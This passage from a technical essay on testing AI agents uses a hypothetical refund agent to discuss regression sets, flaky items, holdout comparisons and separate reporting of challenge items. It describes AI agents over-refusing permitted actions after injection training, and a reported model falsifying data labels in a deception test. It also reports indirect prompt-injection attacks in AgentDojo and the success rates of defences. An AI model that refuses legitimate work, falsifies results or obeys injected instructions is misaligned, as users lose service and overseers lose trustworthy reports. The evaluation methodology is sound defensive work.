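| Exam questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 |
| Recognising hearsay in court | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| Recognising hearsay in court | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 |

The first two rows have the same net gain, but of those two prompts, only the second made passing cases fail. In the last row, 17 of 49 results changed, but the total changed by only one.

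Some of these changes are noise. When Mitra and Mahmud reran an unchanged prompt on the 42 instruction items with GPT-4o-mini, one result changed. In their main run with the same model, ten changed after an edit. This suggests that most of the ten came from the edit, although there was only one rerun and it used a different starting prompt. The tasks were also single questions, and an agent that takes many steps has more chances to vary.

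Across the 17 runs in which the optimizer changed the prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items, which the optimizer had seen, and 5.2 points on test items. About two-thirds of the gain carried over to the test items, but these averages do not show what the prompt changes broke.

An agent can stop solving some tasks even when its average success rate rises sharply. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested an optimized harness on LawBench, where the model has to predict criminal charges. The average success rate rose by 25 points. The original harness solved 53 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. The optimized harness never solved four of those, though it solved seven that the original never had. Chance could explain some of the four losses, since a task with a 2% success rate would go unsolved in 64 attempts about 27% of the time.

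### Unstable items and reruns

An engineer reruns each of the refund agent's four new failures ten times. Three pass nine or ten times, and the fourth fails all ten. The current version passes the fourth item in all ten runs, so the new version has a real regression. The new version's prompt has an added line telling the agent not to ask for details the customer has already given. In the failing item, the customer's message includes a name and an order number, and the agent now accepts these as proof of identity.

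The engineer leaves the original failure out of the count. She chose these items because they failed, so including that failure would make every unstable item look worse than it is.

Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports research in which flaky tests accounted for 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects. Engineers normally treat a flaky test as a defect to remove. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the same behaviour in agent tests, but the variation there usually comes from the agent, and customers experience it too.

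If each of the 200 items passes 99% of the time, the chance that all of them pass in one run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. A release gate (a condition that a version must meet before it ships) that required 200 passes would therefore stop 87% of harmless changes. For an unchanged agent to get a perfect score in 95% of runs, each item would have to pass 99.97% of the time. At 99%, the average score is 198, and an unchanged agent scores 195 or lower in about one run in twenty. A gate that required 195 would have let through the version that skips the identity check.

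Reruns mostly solve false alarms, but they don't help detect an item that has become less reliable and happens to pass its first trial. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in n trials of an item with pass rate p, which is 1 − pⁿ.

| Pass rate after the change | One trial | Three trials | Ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (unchanged) | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
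| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In Cacioli's data, a single comparison missed 179 (42%) of the 425 questions on which the two Llama versions reliably differed over ten attempts each. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable difference. The paper gives the total number of reliable changes for this pair as 426 in one place and 591 in another, so the percentages are approximate.

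The shop can limit both kinds of error with a few rules:

1. After every change, the engineers run each item once and compare the results item by item with a fresh run of the current version. They don't compare with the results from when the items joined the set, because those were all passes.
2. Before a release, they run each item three times.
3. If the new version fails an item that the current version passed, they rerun that item ten times on both versions.
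4. If the new version fails at least two of its ten reruns and the current version passes all ten, the item counts as broken, and the version does not pass the gate until somebody has repaired it.
5. If both versions fail some reruns, the item was already unstable. The engineers run more trials to see whether it has become worse, and log it as a fault in the agent.

With 200 unchanged items that each pass 99% of the time, these rules would wrongly stop about one release in forty. The rules are much worse at catching a small loss of reliability. To detect a drop from 99% to 90% in one item, the engineers could run it 30 times and treat two or more failures as a decline. That would catch the drop about 82% of the time, with a 4% risk of a false alarm. The extra runs are practical for items where a failure would be serious, such as those about identity checks.

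*AgentAssay* reduces the number of trials needed by adapting sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish an item that still passes 99% of the time from one that has dropped to 50%. It accepts a 0.1% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss. Under the standard formula, it can call the item broken after two failed reruns in a row or clear it after five passes in a row.

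Rerunning an item until it passes would hide serious faults, because an item with a 50% pass rate will pass at least once in three attempts 88% of the time. The better measure for a refund agent is pass^k, the chance that all k trials pass. For one item with pass rate p and independent trials, this is pᵏ. If 50 customers make the same request and the agent handles it correctly 99% of the time, the chance that it handles all 50 correctly is only 61%.

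The engineers estimate pass^k from repeated trials as the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed. For nine passes in ten trials and k = 3, that is 84 groups out of 120, or 70%. They should calculate pass^k for each item before averaging. An agent that passes one item every time and another half the time has an average pass rate of 75%, and cubing this gives 42%. But the true average of pass^3 is 56%, because the agent never fails the first item.

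### Comparing two versions on the holdout

The engineers may read every failed regression item, but they may not learn which holdout items changed result. The holdout's keeper can still count the changes. If the new version passes 48 holdout items that the current one failed and fails 18 that the current one passed, the pass rate has risen by 30 items out of 600, or 5 percentage points.

To judge whether chance could explain the rise, the keeper can use a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 534 items with the same result on both versions, since they don't favour either one. If the versions were equally good, each of the 66 changed items would be as likely to improve as to get worse, like a coin toss. The number of improvements would average 33, with a standard deviation of √66/2, or about 4.1. The observed 48 is 15 above the average. With b items fixed and c broken,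 the calculation simplifies to:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (48 − 18) / √66 ≈ 3.7

If the two versions were equally good, a z at least this far from zero in either direction would occur in about one in 4,500 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. The test assumes the items are independent, so if the holdout contains many groups of related requests, the keeper should instead use Miller's clustered standard errors on the item-by-item differences.

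The same test would be the wrong way to judge the failed identity check. On the regression set, one item improved and four got worse. With so few changes, the keeper would use the exact coin-toss probabilities, which give a split at least this uneven 37.5% of the time, so the result would not be statistically significant. With no items repaired, at least six would have to break to reach the usual 5% threshold.

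The test is designed to detect whether one version passes more items overall. The ten reruns have already shown that the new version fails this check, and its successes on other items don't change that. If the agent pays an impostor, the customer who loses the money gains nothing from the 48 requests that the new version handles better. The release decision depends on all the sets together, but the engineers should not dismiss a confirmed failure of this kind on the basis of an average.

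### Optimizers that reject regressions

An optimizer could also check for regressions while it searches, instead of leaving this to engineers afterwards. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares an optimizer that does this with two that do not. All three researchers work at RELAI, which developed the optimizer that checks for regressions.

The researchers compared RELAI's method with GEPA, which rewrote only the prompt, and Meta Harness, which rewrote only the harness code. Each optimizer started with an agent built on GPT-5.5 and had 200 trial runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new tasks, tested the improved agents on all 22, and gave each optimizer another 200 runs to tune on the full set. RELAI's method rejected any edit that helped with new tasks but broke a task the agent could already do.

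The study reports percentages, but each agent attempted each task only twice. Converted to trials, the results look like this:

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after round one (of 24) | All 22 tasks, after round one (of 44) | All 22 tasks, after round two (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 30 | 26 |
| RELAI | 19 | 32 | 34 |

RELAI's method scored highest at each stage, but its final lead over GEPA is two trials. The study's claim that GEPA's first-round agent did worse than the original on the larger set (54.5% against 56.8%) is based on a difference of one trial in 44. The larger set, shown in the middle column, also includes the 12 tasks used for tuning. Without them, 20 trials on new tasks remain, of which the original agent passed 10, GEPA's 7, Meta Harness's 14 and RELAI's 13. Meta Harness therefore did about as well as RELAI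 on the tasks that best measure generalization.

The prompts are better evidence against GEPA than its score is. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second, and included lessons headed with the names of individual tasks. These lessons resemble the copied answers that Lumer and colleagues found. RELAI's prompt contained no task names or expected outputs.

The study cannot show that rejecting regressions caused RELAI's better result. RELAI's method could change prompts, tools, memory and code, while each competing method could change only one of these. The researchers also did not test RELAI's method without its regression rule. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi present the link between regression control and generalization as an interpretation.

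In Meta Harness's second round, every proposed edit did worse than the existing agent, but the final agent included one of them, and the score fell from 30 to 26. A rule to keep the old version unless a new one does better would have prevented this.

Mitra and Mahmud tested a milder measure, telling the optimizer which items its last edit had fixed or broken. On the hearsay task, they ran the optimizer five times with this information and five times without it. An average of 3.1 of the 25 tuning items changed result per round with the information, compared with 5.2 without it. Net gains were about the same, and test accuracy fell by more than 5 points in both cases. The information therefore reduced unintended changes but didn't lead to a better prompt.

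A team that gives its optimizer a strict rule against regressions must also allow for unstable items. If the optimizer rejected every edit after which any of the shop's 200 items failed once, it would discard 87% of harmless edits. The optimizer should confirm a failure with reruns before rejecting an edit, as the engineers do.

### Regressions that no item covers

A regression set can reveal only the failures its items test for. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes and says that neither the company's evals nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems at first.

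The first change, on March 4, reduced how much the agent reasons by default before it acts. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. More test items would not have prevented this mistake, because the company had seen the loss in quality and misjudged how much it mattered.

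The second was a programming error. Anthropic meant to clear the agent's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. From March 26, the software instead cleared it on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive. The error got past code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the error on April 10.

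The third change was a line in the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no regressions in the evals it ran, and released it on April 16. After the complaints, its engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One of those evals showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

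The agent passes the items in a regression set comfortably, so a small loss spread over many tasks is hard to detect with one. A team would need about 870 items to reliably detect a drop of 3 percentage points, assuming a variance of 0.10 in the earlier formula for comparing versions item by item. With its 600 holdout items, the refund shop would miss such a drop about 36% of the time.

Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also said that more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would gradually release changes that might reduce quality. On a smaller scale, the refund shop should run the regression set on the build customers will use, and release a new version to a small share of them first. It can also add an item in which a customer replies after two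 hours, to check that the agent still remembers which kettle arrived cracked.

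## Why challenge items are kept apart from ordinary traffic

The refund shop chose its regression items because the agent already handled them, and its challenge items because it expected the agent to struggle with them. If the shop averaged the challenge items with ordinary requests, the score would depend on how many of each it had. An optimizer working from that average could also learn to turn honest customers away.

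### Hard, rare and adversarial items

A hard item is an ordinary request that agents often fail. Teams usually find them by running one or more models on a large pool of requests and keeping the ones the models get wrong. The shop has no separate group of hard items because its 300 development items already include ordinary requests that the agent fails.

A rare but legitimate item is an honest request that a random sample would seldom include. An engineer can find such items by searching the log for unusual orders, or write them by listing the conditions in the refund policy and combining those that rarely occur together. The order paid partly by gift voucher and partly by an expired card came from such a list. The right outcome is often a refund, so an agent that refuses anything unusual will fail many of these items.

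An adversarial item starts from an attacker's goal, such as a payment to the wrong account. The writer decides what the attacker controls and places the attempt there. The item needs one check for whether the attacker succeeded and another for whether the agent still did any legitimate work the customer asked for. Without the second check, an agent that did nothing would pass.

Pass rates on challenge items don't estimate how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use. If the agent passes 50 of the 100 rare items, it handles half the cases an engineer thought of. Perhaps three customers in 10,000 pay with a voucher and an expired card, but the shop may have four items about them because the engineer noticed four ways to get the refund wrong. Writing 1,000 items instead of 100 would not help, since the larger set would still reflect what its writers found interesting.

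### How a mixed score can fall when the agent improves

Suppose a team keeps ordinary and challenge items in one suite and reports a single pass rate. The score is:

mixed score = w × challenge pass rate + (1 − w) × ordinary pass rate

Here w is the share of items in the suite that are challenge items. It depends only on how many challenge items the team has written and how many ordinary ones it has collected, not on anything customers do.

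Another hypothetical team starts with 900 ordinary items and 100 challenge items. Over the next few months, its security staff write 200 more attacks, and the team drops 200 ordinary items to keep the running cost the same.

| | Ordinary items | Challenge items | w | Ordinary pass rate | Challenge pass rate | Mixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 900 | 100 | 0.1 | 92% | 40% | 86.8% |
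| Later version | 700 | 300 | 0.3 | 94% | 50% | 80.8% |

The later version is better on both kinds of item, but its mixed score is 6 points lower. On the old mixture it would have scored 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 94 = 89.6%. The improvement raised the score by 2.8 points, and the change of mixture lowered it by 8.8. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It could also make a slightly worse version appear to have improved, for example if the team deleted 200 outdated attacks.

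The team could prevent the reversal by holding w constant, but it would still have to justify the value, because w determines how large a gain on challenge items offsets a one-point loss on ordinary requests. That gain is (1 − w)/w points, which is nine points when w is 0.1 and 2.3 points when it is 0.3.

Published scores show that the share of hard items in a test set can decide which system ranks first. *AgentHorizon*, a dataset for testing automated judges of computer-use agents, has 528 hard items and 683 simple ones, and reports scores for each group separately. GPT-5.5, running in the Codex harness, scored 80.9% on the hard items and 92.6% on the simple ones. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, scored 76.0% and 94.6%. Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on successful recordings and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 50%. If the two groups were combined,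 weighted by number of items, GPT-5.5 would lead by 87.5% to 86.5%, but Claude Opus 4.7 would lead if fewer than 29% of the items were hard. Separate scores let readers choose the judge that suits the recordings they have.

### Separate figures in AppWorld and AgentDojo

AppWorld is a simulator in which an agent operates apps to do everyday chores, such as transferring money. *When Should Agents Think?* (2026) counts 9 apps, 457 functions the agent can call, and 750 tasks built from 250 scenarios. AppWorld has a normal test of 168 tasks and a challenge test of 417. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) counts a task as a success only if every check on the agent's reply and the final state of the apps passes, and it reports results on the two tests separately. If it had pooled them, challenge tasks would have made up 71% of the score.

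AgentDojo tests agents in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. It uses indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads while working for a user. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) describes the benchmark as having 97 tasks, 949 test instances and three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share it completes despite an injected instruction. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

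The last two do not add up to 100%, because an agent can serve both the user and the attacker, or neither. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes enforcing security rules at the boundary between an agent and the system it acts on, gives figures for GPT-4.1. In the Slack environment, the unprotected agent completed the user's task in 60.0% of attacked runs and the attacker's in 88.6%, so it must have done both in at least 48.6%. The averages over all four environments were:

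| Defence for GPT-4.1 | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 59.8% | 47.0% |
| Injection detector | 40.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% |
| Kairos | 85.1% | 69.5% | 2.7% |

The detector greatly reduces attack success, but it also cuts the ordinary work the agent completes by more than half, a loss that isn't visible from attack success alone. Kairos did better on all three measures in this test, which its own developers ran.

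Merging the figures can hide how much usefulness an agent loses when the detector is added. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), on training agents to learn from attacks that fooled them, reports a "trade-off" score alongside the three measures. In every row, the score equals utility under attack plus 100 minus attack success. In one group of tasks, the trained agent completed only 7.14% of the attacked tasks but scored 107.14 because no attack succeeded. An agent that did nothing would score 100. By the same formula, GPT-4.1 would score 112.8 with no defence and 114.5 with the detector, even though the detector halved its ordinary usefulness.

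Other tests of filters and guards show similar losses in benign utility. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a filter called PIGuard cut a standard attack's success rate on DeepSeek-v4-Pro from under 10% to zero, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of approved payments on two models that already resisted every attack in a small sample. The list blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and benign utility fell from 100% to 80%.

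A guard can stop most attacks with little loss of ordinary performance. *CT0* (2026) compared several guards on the same agent, which completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and fell for 16 of 64 attacks when it had no guard. With one guard, successful attacks fell to 4, but the agent completed only 13 tasks. With another, successful attacks fell to 2 and the agent still completed 22 tasks. In samples this small, the difference between 2 and 4 successful attacks could be chance, but the loss of ten ordinary tasks is less likely to be. A team that saw only the attack figures would have thought the two guards were about equally good.

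Researchers wrote AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, so they aren't a sample of any company's traffic either. They show how much a defence reduces an agent's benign utility, but that utility doesn't predict the agent's pass rate in a refund shop. The shop has to measure that rate on its own 600 holdout items.

### How tuning on a mixture teaches an agent to refuse

Suppose the refund shop combines the 300 development items and the 200 challenge items early in tuning and gives them all to its optimizer. Many of the attacks involve a change of payment details, so the optimizer tries a rule that sends every request mentioning a different card or account to a staff member.

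| Items | Passed before the rule | Passed after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Development (300) | 255 (85%) | 231 (77%) |
| Rare but legitimate (100) | 50 | 40 |
| Adversarial (100) | 30 | 70 |
| All 500 together | 335 (67.0%) | 341 (68.2%) |

The mixed score has risen, so the optimizer keeps the rule. But 8% of ordinary customers now wait for a person to handle a refund the agent used to handle correctly. The rule raises the mixed score only because attacks make up a fifth of the pool, a far larger share than among real requests. The two challenge rows also move in opposite directions, so the shop should report the rare and adversarial items separately from each other as well as from ordinary traffic.

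The clearest evidence that training can have this effect comes from work on prompt injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) found that an earlier training method, SecAlign, significantly reduced a model's usefulness on legitimate tasks, especially when the model worked as an agent. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked an agent to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and made the change. After training against injections, the model stopped and asked the user for the code.

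Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training examples taught the model a shortcut. The examples consistently penalised the model for following directions in a tool's output and seldom rewarded it for following legitimate ones. A refund agent could learn the same shortcut and ignore a courier's system when it reports a parcel lost and requests a claim number.

To fix this, they had the model invent tasks that it could finish only by acting on a tool's output, then trained it to behave the same way whether or not that output contained a planted instruction. With a Gemma model on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.0% and utility under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, while benign utility fell by only one point. A competing method, SecAlign++, resisted attacks equally well but lost seven points of benign utility.

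The choice of examples may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also train the model differently. When Dhouib and colleagues used the same 5,000 examples for each method, two common methods changed the model's predictions on ordinary questions at least 29 times as much as theirs did. They note that this does not prove such changes cause the loss of usefulness.

The result also varies from model to model. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several small models on 80 harmful requests paired with refusals and 80 harmless requests paired with normal responses. After training, three models still used their tools on 95 to 99% of legitimate requests. Llama-3.2-3B did so on only 80.7%, two others stopped using tools on such requests altogether, and another produced repetitive, broken output. Each model was trained only once, so another run might turn out differently.

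*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) strengthened the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a model's refusals. Unsafe tool calls almost disappeared, but only at strengths that also suppressed legitimate tool use or made the output worse.

Training on attacks risks over-refusal but does not always cause it. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on attacks generated against a smaller model and reports no noticeable loss of benign utility. These studies changed the models themselves and did not test optimizers that edit prompts, which can also be rewarded for over-refusal when they work from a mixed score.

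A high refusal rate does not show that a model was trained on too many attacks. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in long conversations and scored them for refusing permitted actions (over-refusal) and for carrying out prohibited ones. Over-refusal scores ranged from 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 33 for Mistral Large 3. Models that refused more permitted actions also tended to carry out more prohibited ones, with a correlation of about 0.94. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from how well a model distinguishes permitted actions from prohibited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fits this pattern least well, with the second-lowest score for prohibited actions (4) but an over-refusal score of 17, higher than those of several models that carried out more prohibited actions.

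Asif and colleagues also build "safe twins", matched versions of a scenario in which the policy permits the action. The shop can do the same by writing an honest request for each attack. If one item has an impostor asking for a refund to a new card, its twin has a verified customer whose bank has replaced a lost card. The escalation rule would pass the impostor item and fail its twin. The twins are as artificial as the attacks, so they belong in the challenge set. The shop still has to check any new safeguard on ordinary requests.

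### Items chosen because one model failed them

A quick way to make a challenge set is to run the current agent on many requests and keep the ones it fails. The current agent then scores 0% on the set, and almost any replacement will look better. Yan and colleagues had two equally accurate networks, and the second got about 24% of the images right that the first got wrong. On a challenge set built from the first network's errors, the second would therefore score about 24 points higher despite being no better overall.

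Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 language models and four sets of questions. They used a filter called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. A chosen model, the adversary, turns each question into a list of numbers.
2. The filter trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those numbers.
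3. It discards the test questions that most of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. It repeats the process until few questions are left to discard.

The remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On one set, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%. But the models' ranking depended on which one was used as the adversary. Almost every model fell several places when it was the adversary, and none rose.

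The filter also tended to keep questions with doubtful answers. Five people had labelled each question in two of the sets, and they agreed less about the remaining questions when the adversary was stronger. Some may be difficult and others ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A team that keeps every item its agent fails will collect its own grading mistakes in the same way.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a test set filtered to keep the questions an existing model (the adversary) got wrong rewards new models for being "different without being better". Filtering removes the questions the adversary answered correctly, so a new model can top the ranking by making different mistakes, and the set can't show whether it has lost skills the adversary had.

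Two recent benchmarks reduce the problem by using several models to choose items. *Agentic4PDM*, which tests machine fault diagnosis, uses a group of models that is fixed in advance and excludes the agent under test. From each of three public datasets, it takes the 100 samples that the most models in the group get wrong. At least one model must get each sample right, which helps exclude mislabeled samples.

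This protects the agent but puts the models in the group at a disadvantage. Some of those models are also baselines in the experiment, and *Agentic4PDM* acknowledges that part of the agent's apparent gain over them may come from the selection. The comparison with two other agents, ZARA and FETA, is fairer because neither took part in choosing the samples. The agent beat them by about 12 and 19.5 points on a score that gives every type of fault equal weight. A customer's own test set of 330 samples, which nobody had selected for difficulty, gives better evidence of performance in use. On that set, the agent scored 74.0% and ZARA scored 44.2%.

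*AgentHorizon* chose its hard items with three models. To check how much that choice mattered, it also made a separate hard set with each model alone. The sets contained different items but ranked the judges in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.963 to 0.975. These rankings were far more stable than those Phang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the judges' scores on hard items ranged from about 46 to 81%, whereas AFLite left its models' scores so close together that a few answers could change the order. *AgentHorizon* also had people review the labels before the split, and discarded 327 of 850 recordings meant to show success because reviewers could not resolve their doubts.

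The refund shop's best protection is to choose challenge items by what they test, before running any agent on them. If it needs to filter a large pool, it should use several models from different companies, leave out the agent it plans to compare, and record which models it used.

### When weighting can combine the sets

It may seem that one large set could serve both purposes if the team corrected for its composition. Survey statisticians do this routinely. They interview extra people from a small group, then give each of those people less weight in the national figure. The method works when the team knows the probability π that each item had of entering the sample:

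estimated pass rate = (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over all the items the agent passed

Suppose the shop's log holds N = 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 involve gift vouchers. The shop randomly draws 300 voucher requests and 600 others. The agent passes 180 of the voucher requests (60%) and 516 of the others (86%), so the unweighted pass rate is 77.3%. But each voucher item represents 3.3 requests in the log and each of the others represents 165, so the weighted pass rate is 85.7%. The shop can use the same 900 items to get a good estimate for ordinary traffic and to examine voucher requests closely.

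The objection therefore holds for rare requests that the shop draws at random from its log, but not for challenge items, because an engineer wrote them or picked them by hand. Besides its hard samples, *Agentic4PDM* has a second set that falls between these two cases, with one sample from each group of similar signals. Weighting each score by the known size of its group could approximate the result for the full pool, although the samples were not drawn at random within each group. *Agentic4PDM* instead counts every sample equally and describes the result as a measure of coverage, not typical use. No weighting could make the hard samples approximate the full pool, because easier samples had no chance of selection.

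Written attacks have no selection probability, because the engineer didn't draw them from a list of all possible attacks. The shop could guess how common attacks are, but its estimate of how many succeed would depend almost entirely on that guess. In the table above, the agent failed 70 of 100 attacks before the rule. If real attacks succeeded as often, 100,000 requests would include 7 successful attacks at a frequency of one attack per 10,000 requests, and 700 at one per 100. The frequency also depends on the agent, since an attacker who finds a trick that works will use it again and tell others.

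The success rate of a given attack depends on the user task it is paired with. *AutoDojo* grouped AgentDojo's user tasks by how much they left for the agent to decide. With Gemini-2.5-Flash and no defence, attacks in the banking environment succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action most open, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when the user specified everything. A team could therefore raise or lower its attack figure just by changing how it words the customer requests in its test items.

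### Renewing the challenge set

Attacks become outdated as models improve. The two models in *aiAuthZ* resisted an established AgentDojo attack in all 20 test cases without any defence. A perfect score on such items shows that an old attack no longer works, but it is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. In *AutoDojo*, PIGuard stopped every instance of the fixed attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but newly generated attacks got past it 8.2% of the time overall and 13.2% in banking.

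In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write questions to fool a model, trained a stronger model on the results, and repeated the process against the new model, for three rounds in total. This kept the benchmark difficult as models improved, but each round targeted a particular model. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the second and third rounds, while the model those questions had been written to fool scored well below chance. Similarly, new attacks aimed at the current refund agent are useful for finding its weaknesses, but using them to compare it with its successor would be unfair.

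Bowman and Dahl suggest frequent tests on ordinary data and periodic adversarial tests. The shop can do this by adding a batch of challenge items each quarter, when it also refreshes the holdout. It should write a batch sooner if it gives the agent a new tool, because an attacker could also hide an instruction in text from that tool. Reports of attacks on other companies, the shop's own incidents and changes in refund policy are all good sources of challenge items.

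The shop tests both the current and new versions of the agent on each new batch and reports the results under that batch's name and date. Comparing this quarter's score on new attacks with last quarter's score on old ones would repeat the mixed score's error, because both the items and the agent would have changed. Once the agent reliably resists an old attack, the shop moves that item to the regression set.

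Small edits to items can also affect a score. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) changed the wording of tools without changing the threat. Attack success changed considerably on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, renaming a tool that the attack did not need raised attack success by only 0.88 points, with an interval that includes zero. If the shop renames its refund tool, it should rerun the current version of its agent before attributing any change in score to the new version.

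## Reporting each set separately so that rare safety failures stay visible

The refund shop wants to release a new version of its agent, the one with the prompt line that led the agent to accept a name and an order number as proof of identity. The shop has run all four sets on the current and new versions, and whoever decides on the release gets the table below. The engineers, who will keep tuning the agent, learn only whether the new version met the holdout condition.

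| Set | Items | Current version passed | New version passed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 300 | 255 (85.0%) | 282 (94.0%) | +9.0 points |
| Holdout | 600 | 510 (85.0%) | 540 (90.0%) | +5.0 |
| Regression | 200 | 198 (99.0%) | 195 (97.5%) | −1.5 |
| Challenge | 200 | 150 (75.0%) | 130 (65.0%) | −10.0 |
| All four pooled | 1,300 | 1,113 (85.6%) | 1,147 (88.2%) | +2.6 |
| Severe failures on the adversarial items | 100 | 1 | 6 | +5 failures |

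A team that looked only at the pooled score would release the new version, because the development and holdout sets gained a combined 57 passes while the regression and challenge sets lost 23. But 27 of the gained passes are in the development set, which the engineers tuned against. Without that set, the pooled score rises by only 0.7 points, from 85.8% to 86.5%.

The rows are much more informative when read separately. The development gain is almost twice the holdout gain, so part of the development gain is luck or fitting to that set. The holdout gain is real, and about one ordinary customer in twenty would get better treatment. Reruns of the regression failures have already confirmed that the new version skips an identity check. On the challenge set, passes on the 100 rare but legitimate items hardly changed (72 before, 70 after), while passes on the 100 adversarial items fell from 78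 to 60.

A failure such as paying money to the wrong person is severe because it does enough harm that even one occurrence matters. The pooled score gives it the same weight as issuing a refund with a clumsy explanation.

### Why the shop holds the release

The difference between 1 severe failure in 100 trials and 6 in 100 could be due to chance. By Fisher's exact test, seven severe failures scattered at random over two groups of 100 trials would split at least this unevenly about 12% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

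Fisher's test treats the groups as separate samples, but both versions attempted the same items. One item led to a severe failure under both versions, and five did so only under the new one. The coin-toss test used earlier for the regression set gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is still above 5%.

Neither result is evidence that the new version is safe, because the test has little power with only 100 items. If the true rates of severe failure were 1% and 6%, Fisher's test would reach significance in only about three in ten such comparisons.

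The engineers can learn more by rerunning the five new failures ten times on each version, as they do with regression items. The new version fails severely in 36 of its 50 reruns and the current version in none. In four of the five items, an impostor gives a customer's name and order number, which is the fault the regression set had already exposed. So the shop knows what is wrong and which change caused it, and it holds the release.

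Holding the release doesn't have to mean losing the holdout gain. The engineers can delete the prompt line, or move the identity check from the prompt into code that runs before every payment. They then rerun the regression and challenge sets, and request another holdout run only when both pass.

### What a clean holdout proves

Neither version had a severe failure on the 600 holdout items. That is weaker evidence than it may appear. If the true rate of severe failures is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

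(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 600 cases, the bound is 3/600, or 1 in 200. If the agent handles 50,000 requests a day, the shop has not ruled out 250 severe failures a day.

| Independent cases with no severe failure | 95% upper bound | Severe failures a day at that bound | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
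| 100 | about 1 in 34 | about 1,500 | 95% |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 250 | 74% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | less than 0.0001% |

A true rate of 1 in 2,000 would mean 25 severe failures a day, yet about three in four holdouts of this size would show none. To bound the rate below 1 in 10,000, the shop would need about 30,000 cases with no severe failures. A single severe failure among n cases raises the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

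The shop's actual bound is somewhat worse than 1 in 200, because some requests are related and graders miss some failures. If the grader catches only 80% of severe failures, the bound rises to about 1 in 160.

The same arithmetic applies to a real model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

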